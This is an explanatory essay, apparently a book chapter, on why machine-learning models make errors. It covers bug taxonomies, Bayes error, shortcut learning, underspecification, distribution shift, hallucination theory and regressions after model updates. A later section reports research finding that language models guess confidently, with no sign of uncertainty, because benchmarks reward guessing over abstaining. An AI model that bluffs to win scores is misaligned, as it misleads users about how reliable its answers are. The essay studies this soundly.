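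Most of the 109 bugs seem closer to the swapped colours than to the music stand. The researchers focused on the programs that developers write to build models. Their existing list of causes did not fit 72.5 per cent of the bugs, so they sorted those with a second list. Of these, 37 per cent were logic errors, such as steps in the wrong order, and 19 per cent were wrong settings. Under another classification, 53 per cent of the machine-learning bugs concerned training. That category mixes code, settings and data, so the results do not show what share came from faulty data alone.

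The method also leaves out most misclassifications. The sample consisted of problems that developers had closed, and they can rarely close a complaint about a single wrong prediction by fixing the software. The 48 per cent is therefore a share of what programmers recognised as bugs in open-source projects from around 2021. It does not measure how often faulty code causes a detector or chatbot to give a wrong answer today.

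Morovati and colleagues conclude that machine-learning components are more error-prone than other components, relying partly on an earlier estimate from another source that they take up only 10 per cent of development time. That estimate may not apply to the 40 projects in the study. The evidence on repairs is more direct. Fixing a machine-learning bug took more separate code changes than fixing other bugs (a medium-sized difference) and slightly more people, but there was no clear difference in the number of files changed. By these measures, machine-learning bugs were somewhat harder to fix, but programmers could still fix them in the usual way.

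### Whether a wrong prediction is a bug

Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, advises engineers to avoid the term "model bug". He begins with an ordinary function that returns the next day's date. If it gives a wrong date for a single input, it has a bug, even if its owners decide a repair would cost too much. Nobody would call the function correct just because it is right for 99 per cent of dates.

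A model that detects signs of cancer in scans has no specification of that kind. Its developers know that some answers will be wrong, and they would not reject it for an error on one patient. They judge whether it is accurate enough to be useful, which depends on the task. In Kästner's examples, 99 per cent accuracy may be exceptionally good for a cancer prognosis but terrible for avoiding aircraft collisions.

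He concludes that engineers can validate a model but not verify it. He compares training to the work of requirements engineers, who interview users and derive a specification from what they hear. A training program similarly derives rules from data, so the trained model can be treated as a specification and judged on whether it is a good one.

The argument works for one wrong answer but less well for a pattern of them. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a hypothetical obstacle detector for trains that is right 99.99 per cent of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. It would meet a requirement for average accuracy but violate any sensible requirement for detecting wheelchair users. Since one wrong answer can be the first sign of such a pattern, an engineer who receives a complaint about a music stand should at least test other music stands before dismissing the complaint.

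Zhang and colleagues define a machine-learning bug as any imperfection in a machine-learning item that makes existing conditions differ from required ones. Testers may have to look for it in the data, the training code or the library. This is difficult because a tester needs to know the right output to recognise a wrong one, and developers often build a model precisely because they have no other way to get the answer. Testers call this the oracle problem.

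Some tests avoid the problem by comparing outputs with each other, which requires no labels. If a tester mirrors a picture of a corridor, any gun in it is still a gun, so a detector that changes its answer must be wrong about one of the two pictures. DeepXplore, a tool that Zhang and colleagues cite, found thousands of incorrect behaviours in driving systems by giving several models the same input and looking for disagreements. Such tests cannot find errors that the compared outputs share, so a detector passes if it reports a gun in both the picture of the music stand and its mirror image.

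The two positions are closer than they sound. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the music-stand alarm reveals a bug if the requirements rule out alerts for music stands. If the requirements allow false alarms on 5 per cent of harmless pictures, one such alarm does not violate them. Kästner would agree with both statements. He objects to the word "bug" mainly because it brings expectations from traditional testing, where every wrong output counts as one.

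In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) discuss how makers use words like "bug" to avoid blame. They build on a 1996 paper in which Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of the 2022 paper, observed that people in the software industry treated bugs as natural hazards of any large system, for which nobody had to answer. Machine learning makes that excuse more plausible because some misclassifications are unavoidable. Developers distrust a model that scores 100 per cent, since it has probably fitted its training examples too closely to work on new ones.

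Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94 per cent. If it performs as promised, its developers can say they expected some wrong diagnoses. If it performs much worse, they can blame a "bug" instead of admitting that they were negligent or that the model generalises poorly. In both cases, a patient whose cancer it missed may find that nobody takes responsibility.

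A hospital can check the detector's claimed accuracy by establishing the patients' true diagnoses and counting the errors. At 94 per cent accuracy, the detector should make about 60 errors in 1,000 patients, and chance would rarely push the number outside the range from 45 to 75. If the hospital counts 100, the developers need to find a cause other than chance. A count of 60 would confirm the claimed accuracy, but 94 per cent may still be too low for the detector's purpose.

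The claim that errors are inevitable can also count against a maker who relies on it, because inevitable errors are foreseeable. *Planning for Mistakes* advises designers to treat every model as an unreliable component and to build the rest of the system so that a wrong prediction does little harm. The NTSB judged Uber by a similar standard after the Tempe crash. Whether a court would call the result a defect is a separate, legal question.

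Cooper and colleagues add that the set of errors considered inevitable changes over time. Some bugs that programmers once excused now look like sloppy work because debugging tools have improved. The same may be happening with wrong labels, now that software can flag likely mistakes in a data set for people to check.

Kane (2025), in *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, worries about the public. After decades of experience with ordinary software, most people know that bugs can do serious harm and that programmers can fix them. Kane argues that this knowledge misleads people about systems such as ChatGPT, and lists five beliefs that are true of ordinary software but not of these systems:

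- Mistakes in the code cause the problems.
- Careful analysis of the code will find them.
- A bug does not come back once somebody has fixed it.
- The same program does the same thing every time.
- Developers can write a specification first and then build software that meets it.

Kane attributes most bad behaviour in AI systems to training data, which nobody can read through as they might read code. One popular data set contains about 11.25 trillion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 85,000 years to finish it. Developers who find a mistake in a chatbot's reasoning can therefore only guess which data caused it, and they usually respond by training on more data. Kane acknowledges that research at Anthropic partly explains why models behave as they do, but says significant gaps remain.

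The warning is useful, particularly for officials who expect a company to "patch" a chatbot, but the contrast with ordinary software is overstated. Kane concedes in a footnote that a bug can return to any program unless programmers test for it. Kane also admits that the general claims about ordinary software don't hold for distributed systems, parallel code and complicated interactions between software and people. Those exceptions include much of the software that banks, airlines and hospitals depend on. An AI system's code is also sometimes at fault, as with the swapped colours.

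### The case against the contrast

Conventional software is less tidy than the comparison between the music stand and the swapped colours suggests. In 1993, Robyn Lutz published a study of 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that affected safety arose most often because the documented requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because people had misunderstood how the software would interact with the rest of the system. Her sample came from integration and system testing, so programmers had probably removed many simple coding mistakes already. Even so, the study shows that careful engineers can write software that works as they intended but doesn't do what the system needs.

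Nancy Leveson, who studies the role of software in accidents, has long argued that most such accidents stem from flawed requirements and far fewer from coding mistakes. The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, is a well-known example. Investigators thought it most likely that the touchdown sensors produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. The hand-written code registered this as a landing, in effect a false alarm, and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The software requirements had not mentioned that the legs could produce such a signal.

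O'Reilly's *Quality Assurance, Errors, and AI* likewise attributes the most important bugs to misunderstandings, including when programmers correctly implement a specification that does not reflect what the customer needs. Kästner gives the example of a flawless function for the Gregorian calendar delivered to a customer who needed the Hebrew calendar.

The hospital software that ranked patients by cost failed for the same kind of reason as the calendar function. But the calendar function comes with a sentence that names the Gregorian calendar, while the choice of cost as a target may appear only as a column name in the training data.

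### Which of the six differences hold up

Reproducibility does not separate the two kinds of error, and a model's error can be easier to reproduce than a conventional bug. Suppose that two parts of an ordinary program each add one to a count of alerts at the same moment. Both read 7 and both write 8, so one alert goes uncounted. This happens only when the timing coincides almost exactly, and an engineer may rerun the program a thousand times without seeing it. Avižienis and colleagues wrote that most of the development faults left in large and complex software are elusive, meaning hard to reproduce. By contrast, the model gives the saved picture of the music stand the same score every time the engineer runs it.

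Chatbots are less repeatable than conventional software, partly because companies deliberately make their replies vary and partly because a small change in a prompt can greatly change the answer. Misclassifications cluster in particular kinds of input and are no more random than bugs. According to *Planning for Mistakes*, bugs recur in a similar way, since copies of a program fail on the same inputs and even independent versions of one algorithm often contain similar bugs.

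Misclassifications and conventional bugs differ in visibility only by degree. A misclassification triggers no error message, so a missed gun may go unnoticed indefinitely. An ordinary program may crash or display an error message, but many conventional bugs are just as hard to notice, such as one that miscalculates a tax bill for years. In the sample from Morovati and colleagues, about 52 per cent of the machine-learning bugs caused a crash, while 39 per cent produced incorrect behaviour.

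Both conventional software and AI systems also vary in how people can find out the right answer. Engineers write ordinary programs to simulate a bridge in a storm because they don't know how the bridge will behave, so they face the oracle problem too. Anybody who looks at a clear picture of the music stand can see that it is not a gun, but having people check millions of pictures is usually too expensive. With sepsis or a person's future medical needs, experts may disagree or the answer may come too late.

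AI systems and conventional software differ less in their written specifications than it first appears. Kästner acknowledges that ordinary software rarely has complete, formal specifications and that engineers routinely work from vague, partial descriptions. Software engineers also rarely establish correctness, according to the course slides *Model Correctness and Accuracy* (Wu and Kästner, 2024). Testing finds bugs without showing that none remain, and teams often settle for "good enough".

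Still, programmers can usually write a missing rule once they know they need it. The lander's programmers could have made its software discard any touchdown signal recorded before the legs finished unfolding. Nobody can write a comparable rule for telling music stands from rifles in a grid of pixels.

AI developers leave some requirements unwritten out of habit. Echeverría, Derr and colleagues (2026) report that developers still largely limit their tests to properties of the model, such as its accuracy. They neglect requirements that come from the surrounding system, such as how many inputs the model must handle or how well it must cope with unusual ones. *From Failure to Alignment*, a paper for an August 2026 conference on requirements, argues that engineers still need a systematic process for working out what a machine-learning system should do. A school, for example, could state how many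 false alarms a day its staff can handle.

The cause of an error is harder to isolate in a trained model than in conventional software. Even when a conventional program fails because of a bad requirement, investigators can often point to the sentence that was wrong or missing and to the code that followed from it. Waymo could identify the release that introduced its school-bus fault, which narrowed the search, but identifying a release is not the same as finding the cause inside a trained model. In the gun detector, the parameters that gave the music stand its high score also help the model recognise rifles, so there is no separate faulty part for an engineer to remove.

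Repairing a trained network guarantees less than repairing conventional code. Conventional repairs can also cause new faults, and proofs that a program meets its specification are laborious and rare, but an engineer can read repaired image-loading code and work out that it will put the colours in the right order for every picture. Researchers can prove some limited facts about trained networks, for example that slight changes in brightness will not alter the answer for one particular picture, but they cannot prove that a retrained detector will never again mistake a music stand for a gun.

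## Why trained models keep making these errors

After the false alarm over the music stand, the makers of the hypothetical gun detector could collect more pictures or train a larger network, but whether either would help depends on what caused the mistake. More data or a larger network can't correct a wrong target, such as the hospital software's use of cost to rank patients. Models with sound labels and targets also make errors, some of which would remain even with unlimited data.

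### When the picture does not settle the class

A toy pistol and a real one can look identical on a grainy school camera. No classifier can tell them apart from that picture, so the best it can do is pick whichever object is more common in such pictures.

Let P(*k* | *x*) be the probability that an input *x* belongs to class *k*. A classifier that always picks the most probable class is wrong about *x* with probability 1 minus the largest of these values. The average over all the inputs a system meets is the lowest possible error, which statisticians call the Bayes error:

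lowest possible error = average over *x* of (1 − max P(*k* | *x*))

Suppose a school's cameras photograph many pistol-shaped objects, each either a toy or a real pistol (the figures here are invented). In 60 per cent of the pictures, the details show which it is. Another 30 per cent are blurred, and 80 per cent of the objects in them are toys. The last 10 per cent show only an outline, and 55 per cent of those objects are toys. The best classifier labels everything in the two unclear groups a toy, and its error rate is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.45, or 10.5 per cent.

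More data would help a model estimate these proportions, and a larger network might use them better, but neither could bring the error rate below 10.5 per cent. A sharper camera or a second angle could lower that limit by changing the input. The formula also weights all mistakes equally, whereas a school would probably accept a higher error rate to miss fewer guns.

Nobody knows the lowest possible error for real photographs, because calculating it requires the true class probabilities. Disagreement among careful reviewers gives a rough idea of it, although a model may pick up details that people overlook.

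### Kinds of input that nobody has collected

The training pictures might contain no music stands at all. Engineers can estimate how often a system will meet things missing from its data with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If *n* is the number of observations and *n*₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once among them, then:

chance that the next input is of a new kind ≈ *n*₁ / *n*

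The share of observations in a collection whose kind occurs only once estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. Removing an observation leaves none of its kind only if that kind occurred once. If a collection of a million observations includes 20,000 kinds that occur exactly once, then 20,000 observations would have looked new compared with the rest, so the next one has about a 2 per cent chance of being new. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the kinds seen once as a proxy for how many new ones further sampling would turn up.

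More training data reduces the chance that a model will meet a kind of case it has never seen, but often slowly. For example, when the frequency of each kind is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the chance falls with the square root of the number of observations. If the chance is 2 per cent with one million observations, reducing it to 0.2 per cent then takes a total of 100 million. A larger model does not change this chance, though it may handle new kinds of cases better.

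The estimate of how likely the next input is to be of a new kind assumes that it comes from the same source as the earlier ones, so a million pictures from Arizona are little help in predicting snow in Boston. The estimate also depends on how finely inputs are divided into kinds. If every distinct photograph counts as its own kind, nearly every kind has occurred only once and the estimate is close to 100 per cent. A new kind of input also does not always cause an error. A gun detector that was never trained on pictures of trombones may still correctly report no gun when shown one. To do this, it relies on a pattern from its training, which it may have learnt wrongly.

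### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) produced one with simple drawings of stars and moons in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network trained on these pictures correctly classified new ones with the same layout, but it did no better than random guessing when the researchers changed the positions.

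At least three rules fit the training pictures. A model could use the shape, the position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data indicates which rule the researchers wanted.

Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that a model detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the model had learnt to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, identifying the hospital was enough to make reasonably good predictions.

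Such a shortcut can improve a model's test results even if the model has learnt nothing about lungs. Suppose that two hospitals each supply 1,000 scans, and that 30 per cent of patients at the first and 2 per cent at the second have pneumonia. A model that uses only the token will score every scan from the first hospital higher than any from the second. If a tester picks one scan with pneumonia and one without at random, the model will rank the one with pneumonia higher 76 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. At a third hospital, where every scan carries the same unfamiliar token, the model will score all the scans the same, and the figure will drop to 50 per cent.

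*Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar mistake from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Developers compared scans of Covid-19 patients with a widely used collection of children's chest scans, and the resulting models distinguished adults from children instead of detecting the disease.

More scans from the same sources would only have strengthened these shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even data sets several orders of magnitude larger still contain many opportunities for shortcuts. Different data, such as scans of adults without Covid-19, can help by breaking the link between the shortcut and the label. A different model design sometimes helps too. For example, a convolutional network could not have learnt the positions of the stars and moons, because it looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture.

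A shortcut can be the most accurate option on the test set. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, discuss a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have based their judgement on information that the photograph lacked. If so, a model that ignored the ink would score worse on similar photographs, and engineers who chose the model with the best test score would choose one that relied on the ink. In use, the photographs would have no ink, because the model is supposed to help doctors reach that judgement.

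### Models that tie on the test

A model that has learned the wrong rule often does as well in testing as one that has learned the right rule. D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for cases where many different models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently in use. Which of these models the engineers get depends on details that nobody meant to affect the result.

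To demonstrate this, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same ImageNet pictures with the same program. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting values of the parameters. The researchers also ran the last stage of training 30 times for BiT, a much larger model that had already learnt from another huge image collection. They then tested all 80 models on ordinary ImageNet pictures, severely degraded copies of those pictures, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

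| Test pictures | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 ResNet-50 copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. If accuracy followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about 11 percentage points apart on pixelated pictures, compared with half a point on ordinary ones. Choosing the copy that did best on ordinary pictures would not have helped, because the researchers found no clear correlation between accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy on degraded ones.

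BiT, the larger model, was far more accurate on every test, but its copies still differed more on degraded pictures than on ordinary ones. With altered contrast, they varied more than the ResNet-50 copies did. All 30 BiT copies started from the same partly trained network, so the table probably understates how much they would vary if engineers trained each one from scratch.

A model's fairness may also depend on the seed. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier had similar overall accuracy, but some appeared more unequal across skin types than others. The evidence is weaker here, since chance could easily explain the variation in three of the four skin types the researchers analysed.

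Differences between seeds still complicate medical research. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that 86 per cent of papers on classifying medical images have more than a 5 per cent chance of wrongly claiming that one model outperforms another. That estimate did not account for underspecification. In the paper's preliminary simulations, including the variation between seeds increased the evidence needed to support such a claim.

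Accurate models can also break rules people take for granted. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained separate models to predict a person's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years, and so on up to ten. The risk over ten years cannot be lower than the risk over nine. Yet for more than 99 per cent of patients, the neural networks' predicted risk fell at least once as the period grew longer. With logistic regression, a much simpler method, this happened for about 20 per cent of patients. Accuracy did not reliably indicate which models broke the rule.

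More data from the same source would not separate most of these models, because they all predict such data about equally well. Pixelated training pictures would help separate models that handle pixelation well from those that don't, but an engineer would first have to think of pixelation. Engineers can also build a rule into the model, such as that a particular risk must rise over time, but only if they can write the rule down.

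### New conditions and misplaced confidence

A test score predicts performance only on inputs like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. A class may become rarer, as guns do when a detector moves from a test set to a school. The same objects may look different through a new camera, or a feature may stop predicting the class, as when the surgical ink disappears. Language models also face distribution shift. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models may answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because that version of the question is rare in their training text.

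A model often fails to report low confidence when conditions change because it calculates its confidence from the same features as its answer. If it recognises pneumonia by a metal token in the X-ray, a clear image of the token will make it confident, whatever the lungs look like.

The way a model calculates confidence can make this worse. Many two-class models compute a raw score *z* and convert it into a confidence of 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). Suppose that *z* is the rescaled gamma-ray reading from the earlier example, which normally runs from −3 to +3. A reading of 3 gives a confidence of 95 per cent. If somebody forgets to rescale the data and enters 75, the confidence is 100 per cent to about 30 decimal places. The formula measures how far the input lies from the boundary between the classes, and an input unlike anything in the training data can lie very far from it.

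Engineers can calibrate a model so that its confidence matches how often it is right, but the calibration may hold only under familiar conditions. D'Amour and colleagues tested models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two copies that differed only in their random seed had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera used in training, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type. A clinic with photographs from only the first four types could not have known which copy to trust on the fifth.

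Photographs from the fifth camera would probably solve the problem for that camera. They would not make the model's confidence reliable on a sixth.

### How language models come to make false statements

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce, arise for the same statistical reasons as misclassifications. It introduces the theory with an example from November 2025, when researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers. The paper is the peer-reviewed version of work first published in September 2025, and three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

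Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, teaches it to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. The trained model assigns a probability to every possible text. Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, with |*V*| and |*E*| as the number of texts in each. They then consider the problem of classifying a given text as valid or not. Half of the examples come from the training text, which they assume has no errors, and half are errors picked at random.

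Any language model can serve as a classifier for this problem. It counts as answering "valid" if it gives the text a probability above 1/|*E*|, and "error" otherwise. If it misclassifies a share *m* of the examples, the share of errors among the texts it generates is at least:

generated errors ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here *δ*, the measure of miscalibration, is the difference between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the source of its training data.

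The proof deals separately with the classifier's two possible mistakes. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it generates the error more than twice as often as the error appears in the classification examples. If the classifier rejects a valid text, the model has given that text too little probability. But a calibrated model generates texts from below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training source. Valid texts contribute a probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*| to this output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must be errors.

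Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training text, and the model never abstains and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. The classifier's threshold is 1/364, since 364 dates are wrong. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies all the valid examples, which are half of the total. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, which is consistent with a model that guesses at random being wrong 364 times in 365.

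Turing's estimate gives a rough minimum error rate across many such facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get roughly 20 per cent or more of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The full theorem subtracts several corrections from this minimum. With a billion training examples, they lower it to about 19 per cent, before any allowance for miscalibration. With a million, the correction for sample size alone is nearly 12 percentage points.

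This result depends on the strong assumptions that each fact has one right answer, and that this answer is equally likely to be any of the options and unrelated to every other fact. Birthdays nearly fit these assumptions, but many facts don't. For example, a person who finished school in 1995 was probably born in the late 1970s, so a model can often do better than chance on a birth year it has never seen. The theory also assumes that users ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data.

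A model can make many errors even when the lower bound on its error rate is low. Books and articles usually appear many times online, so few of them should occur only once, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such information.

More data can remove an error of this kind if it repeats the missing fact, which is why models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. A better model can remove errors caused by poor design. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in each of ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It processes words in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Better reasoning cannot recover facts that nobody wrote down, such as some people's birthdays.

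### Scoring that rewards guessing

The bound applies to models immediately after pretraining, and it does not make false statements inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, which is how it would avoid the bound. After pretraining, developers can also train a model to abstain, so the bound alone does not explain why false statements persist.

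Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has a 10 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing always gives the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

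A penalty for wrong answers can discourage guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points and abstaining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is greater than *t*. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, the model should answer only if that chance is above 75 per cent.

For the 2026 paper, researchers tested four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. They then had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

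| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. The models were also overconfident. In some runs, the researchers told the models that abstaining would earn 75 or 90 per cent of the credit for a right answer. Without the check, all four models would have scored higher in those runs by answering "I don't know" every time.

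The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise caution, but not that developers have rejected safer models for this reason. Vempala (2025), who co-authored the theory, goes further in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, arguing that training which treats "I don't know" as an error destroys a model's calibration. Consistent with this, published measurements show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. That comparison does not separate the effect of penalising abstention from the effects of everything else that changed.

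Critics have questioned both the definitions and the mathematics. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) notes that people disagree about what counts as a hallucination. The theory largely avoids this dispute because its main bound holds for any division of texts into valid ones and errors. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier theorem, published by Kalai and Vempala in 2024. Without an extra assumption about how regular the probabilities of facts are, that theorem guarantees nothing once the training collection is large enough. This criticism shows how much such results can depend on assumptions about facts the model has never seen, though it does not directly affect the 2025 bound.

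Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question, but they acknowledge a practical limit. Real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model could learn to be cautious when a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't.

### Whether scale removes the errors or moves them

An optimistic reading of this evidence is that larger models and data sets are steadily removing these errors. BiT was right on more than half of the pixelated pictures, compared with a fifth for ResNet-50. Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early language models, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, although OpenAI is describing its own product. Many of the ImageNet pictures that every classifier in Guo's study got wrong were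 mislabelled, so some apparent failures were not model errors.

On a more pessimistic reading, scale removes errors on common inputs but leaves them on rarer ones. This describes factual questions well. Models now seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but they may still invent one for someone whose obituary appeared once in their training data. D'Amour and colleagues suspected that something similar might happen with images, and that underspecification could account for a growing share of the remaining errors as models grew.

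Their own results for images fall between the two readings. BiT made 43 per cent fewer errors than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures, and between 30 and 46 per cent fewer on each of the other tests in the table. Errors therefore fell by roughly similar proportions on every test, and unusual pictures remained much harder than ordinary ones. The models differ in both training data and size, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences helped. Both models also date from 2020 or earlier, so the results cannot show how current models would do.

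Even if error rates fall everywhere, the number of people affected can grow. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors per input but people use it on 100 times as many inputs, the total number of errors rises tenfold. The remaining errors also become harder to find in advance. A tester needs about 300,000 correctly labelled inputs from the conditions of use to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that occurs once in 100,000 inputs.

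## Why repairs do not settle the matter

After someone reports that the hypothetical gun detector mistook a music stand for a gun, its developers can retrain the model, add a rule to block that answer, let the system decline to answer, or restore an older version. Any of these can stop the reported error, but each also changes how the system treats other inputs, including many that nobody is checking.

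### How one correction changes other answers

Retraining on new pictures of music stands lowers their scores by changing parameters that the model also uses for other objects, so those objects' scores change too.

A toy detector with a few parameters shows how this happens. It adds up one weight for each feature it finds to get a raw score *z*, then converts this into a confidence of 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). In the picture of the music stand, it finds a long dark tube, a hand gripping the tube and a metal joint. Their weights add up to 2.59, which gives a confidence of 93 per cent that the object is a gun.

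With the logarithmic loss, one training step on this picture changes the weight of each of its features by −*η*(*s* − *y*), where *s* is the confidence, *y* is the label (0 for "no gun") and *η* is the step size. If *η* is 1, each of the three weights falls by 0.93. The raw score drops to −0.20 and the confidence to 0.45, so a detector with a threshold of 0.7 no longer raises an alarm.

A picture of a half-hidden rifle also contains the tube and the hand. Its raw score falls by 2 × 0.93, or 1.86, although this training step never used the picture. If the score was 2 before, the confidence falls from 88 to 53 per cent and the detector now misses the rifle.

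Developers limit this side effect by mixing the new pictures with the old ones, so that later training steps raise the scores for rifles again. This protects the average over the training pictures but guarantees nothing about any particular picture outside them.

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) named this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. The principle applies to changes in input features as well as to retraining on new examples. They write that if engineers add, remove or alter one feature, the weights of all the others may change. The slogan exaggerates a little, since most answers usually stay the same after an update, and researchers have measured how many change.

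### Negative flips

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a negative flip as an input that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the fraction of test inputs that are negative flips.

Suppose that the old version is right on 92 of 100 inputs. The new version corrects five of the eight errors but gets three inputs wrong that the old version got right, so its accuracy is 94 per cent and its negative flip rate is 3 per cent. The developer can truthfully announce fewer errors, but half of the six errors are new, and three users now get wrong answers where they used to get right ones.

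An update can turn right answers wrong even when it doesn't improve overall accuracy. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Each was right on 78.3 per cent of ImageNet pictures, but they gave different answers on 10.4 per cent. If half of those differences were right answers turned wrong, replacing one copy with the other would break about 5.2 per cent of all answers. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with one of these far more accurate classifiers still broke about 3 per cent.

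Language models show the same pattern. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared five pairs of successive, publicly downloadable models. They divided the flips by the number of inputs the old version got right, which gives higher figures (3.3 per cent instead of 3 in the example above). The rate ranged from 2.6 per cent for one update on school arithmetic to 55.2 per cent for another on competition mathematics. In the latter, the old version had solved only 449 problems and the new one failed 248 of them, although its overall accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points.

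Chance may explain some of these flips, because Sheng and Lu took one answer per question from each model. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of models each question ten times. Judging by a single answer would have missed 42 per cent of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and wrongly flagged 25 per cent of the rest.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 900 questions and tasks 50 times each on three commercial OpenAI models. They counted an item as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. When they shuffled the version labels at random, essentially no items met both criteria.

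| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following exact instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
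| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following exact instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which these models often give inconsistent answers, so the shares would probably be smaller on easier tests. The drop in the last row shrinks from 3.9 points to 0.04 if the scoring allows small departures from the required format. A person reading the replies might not notice a decline, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

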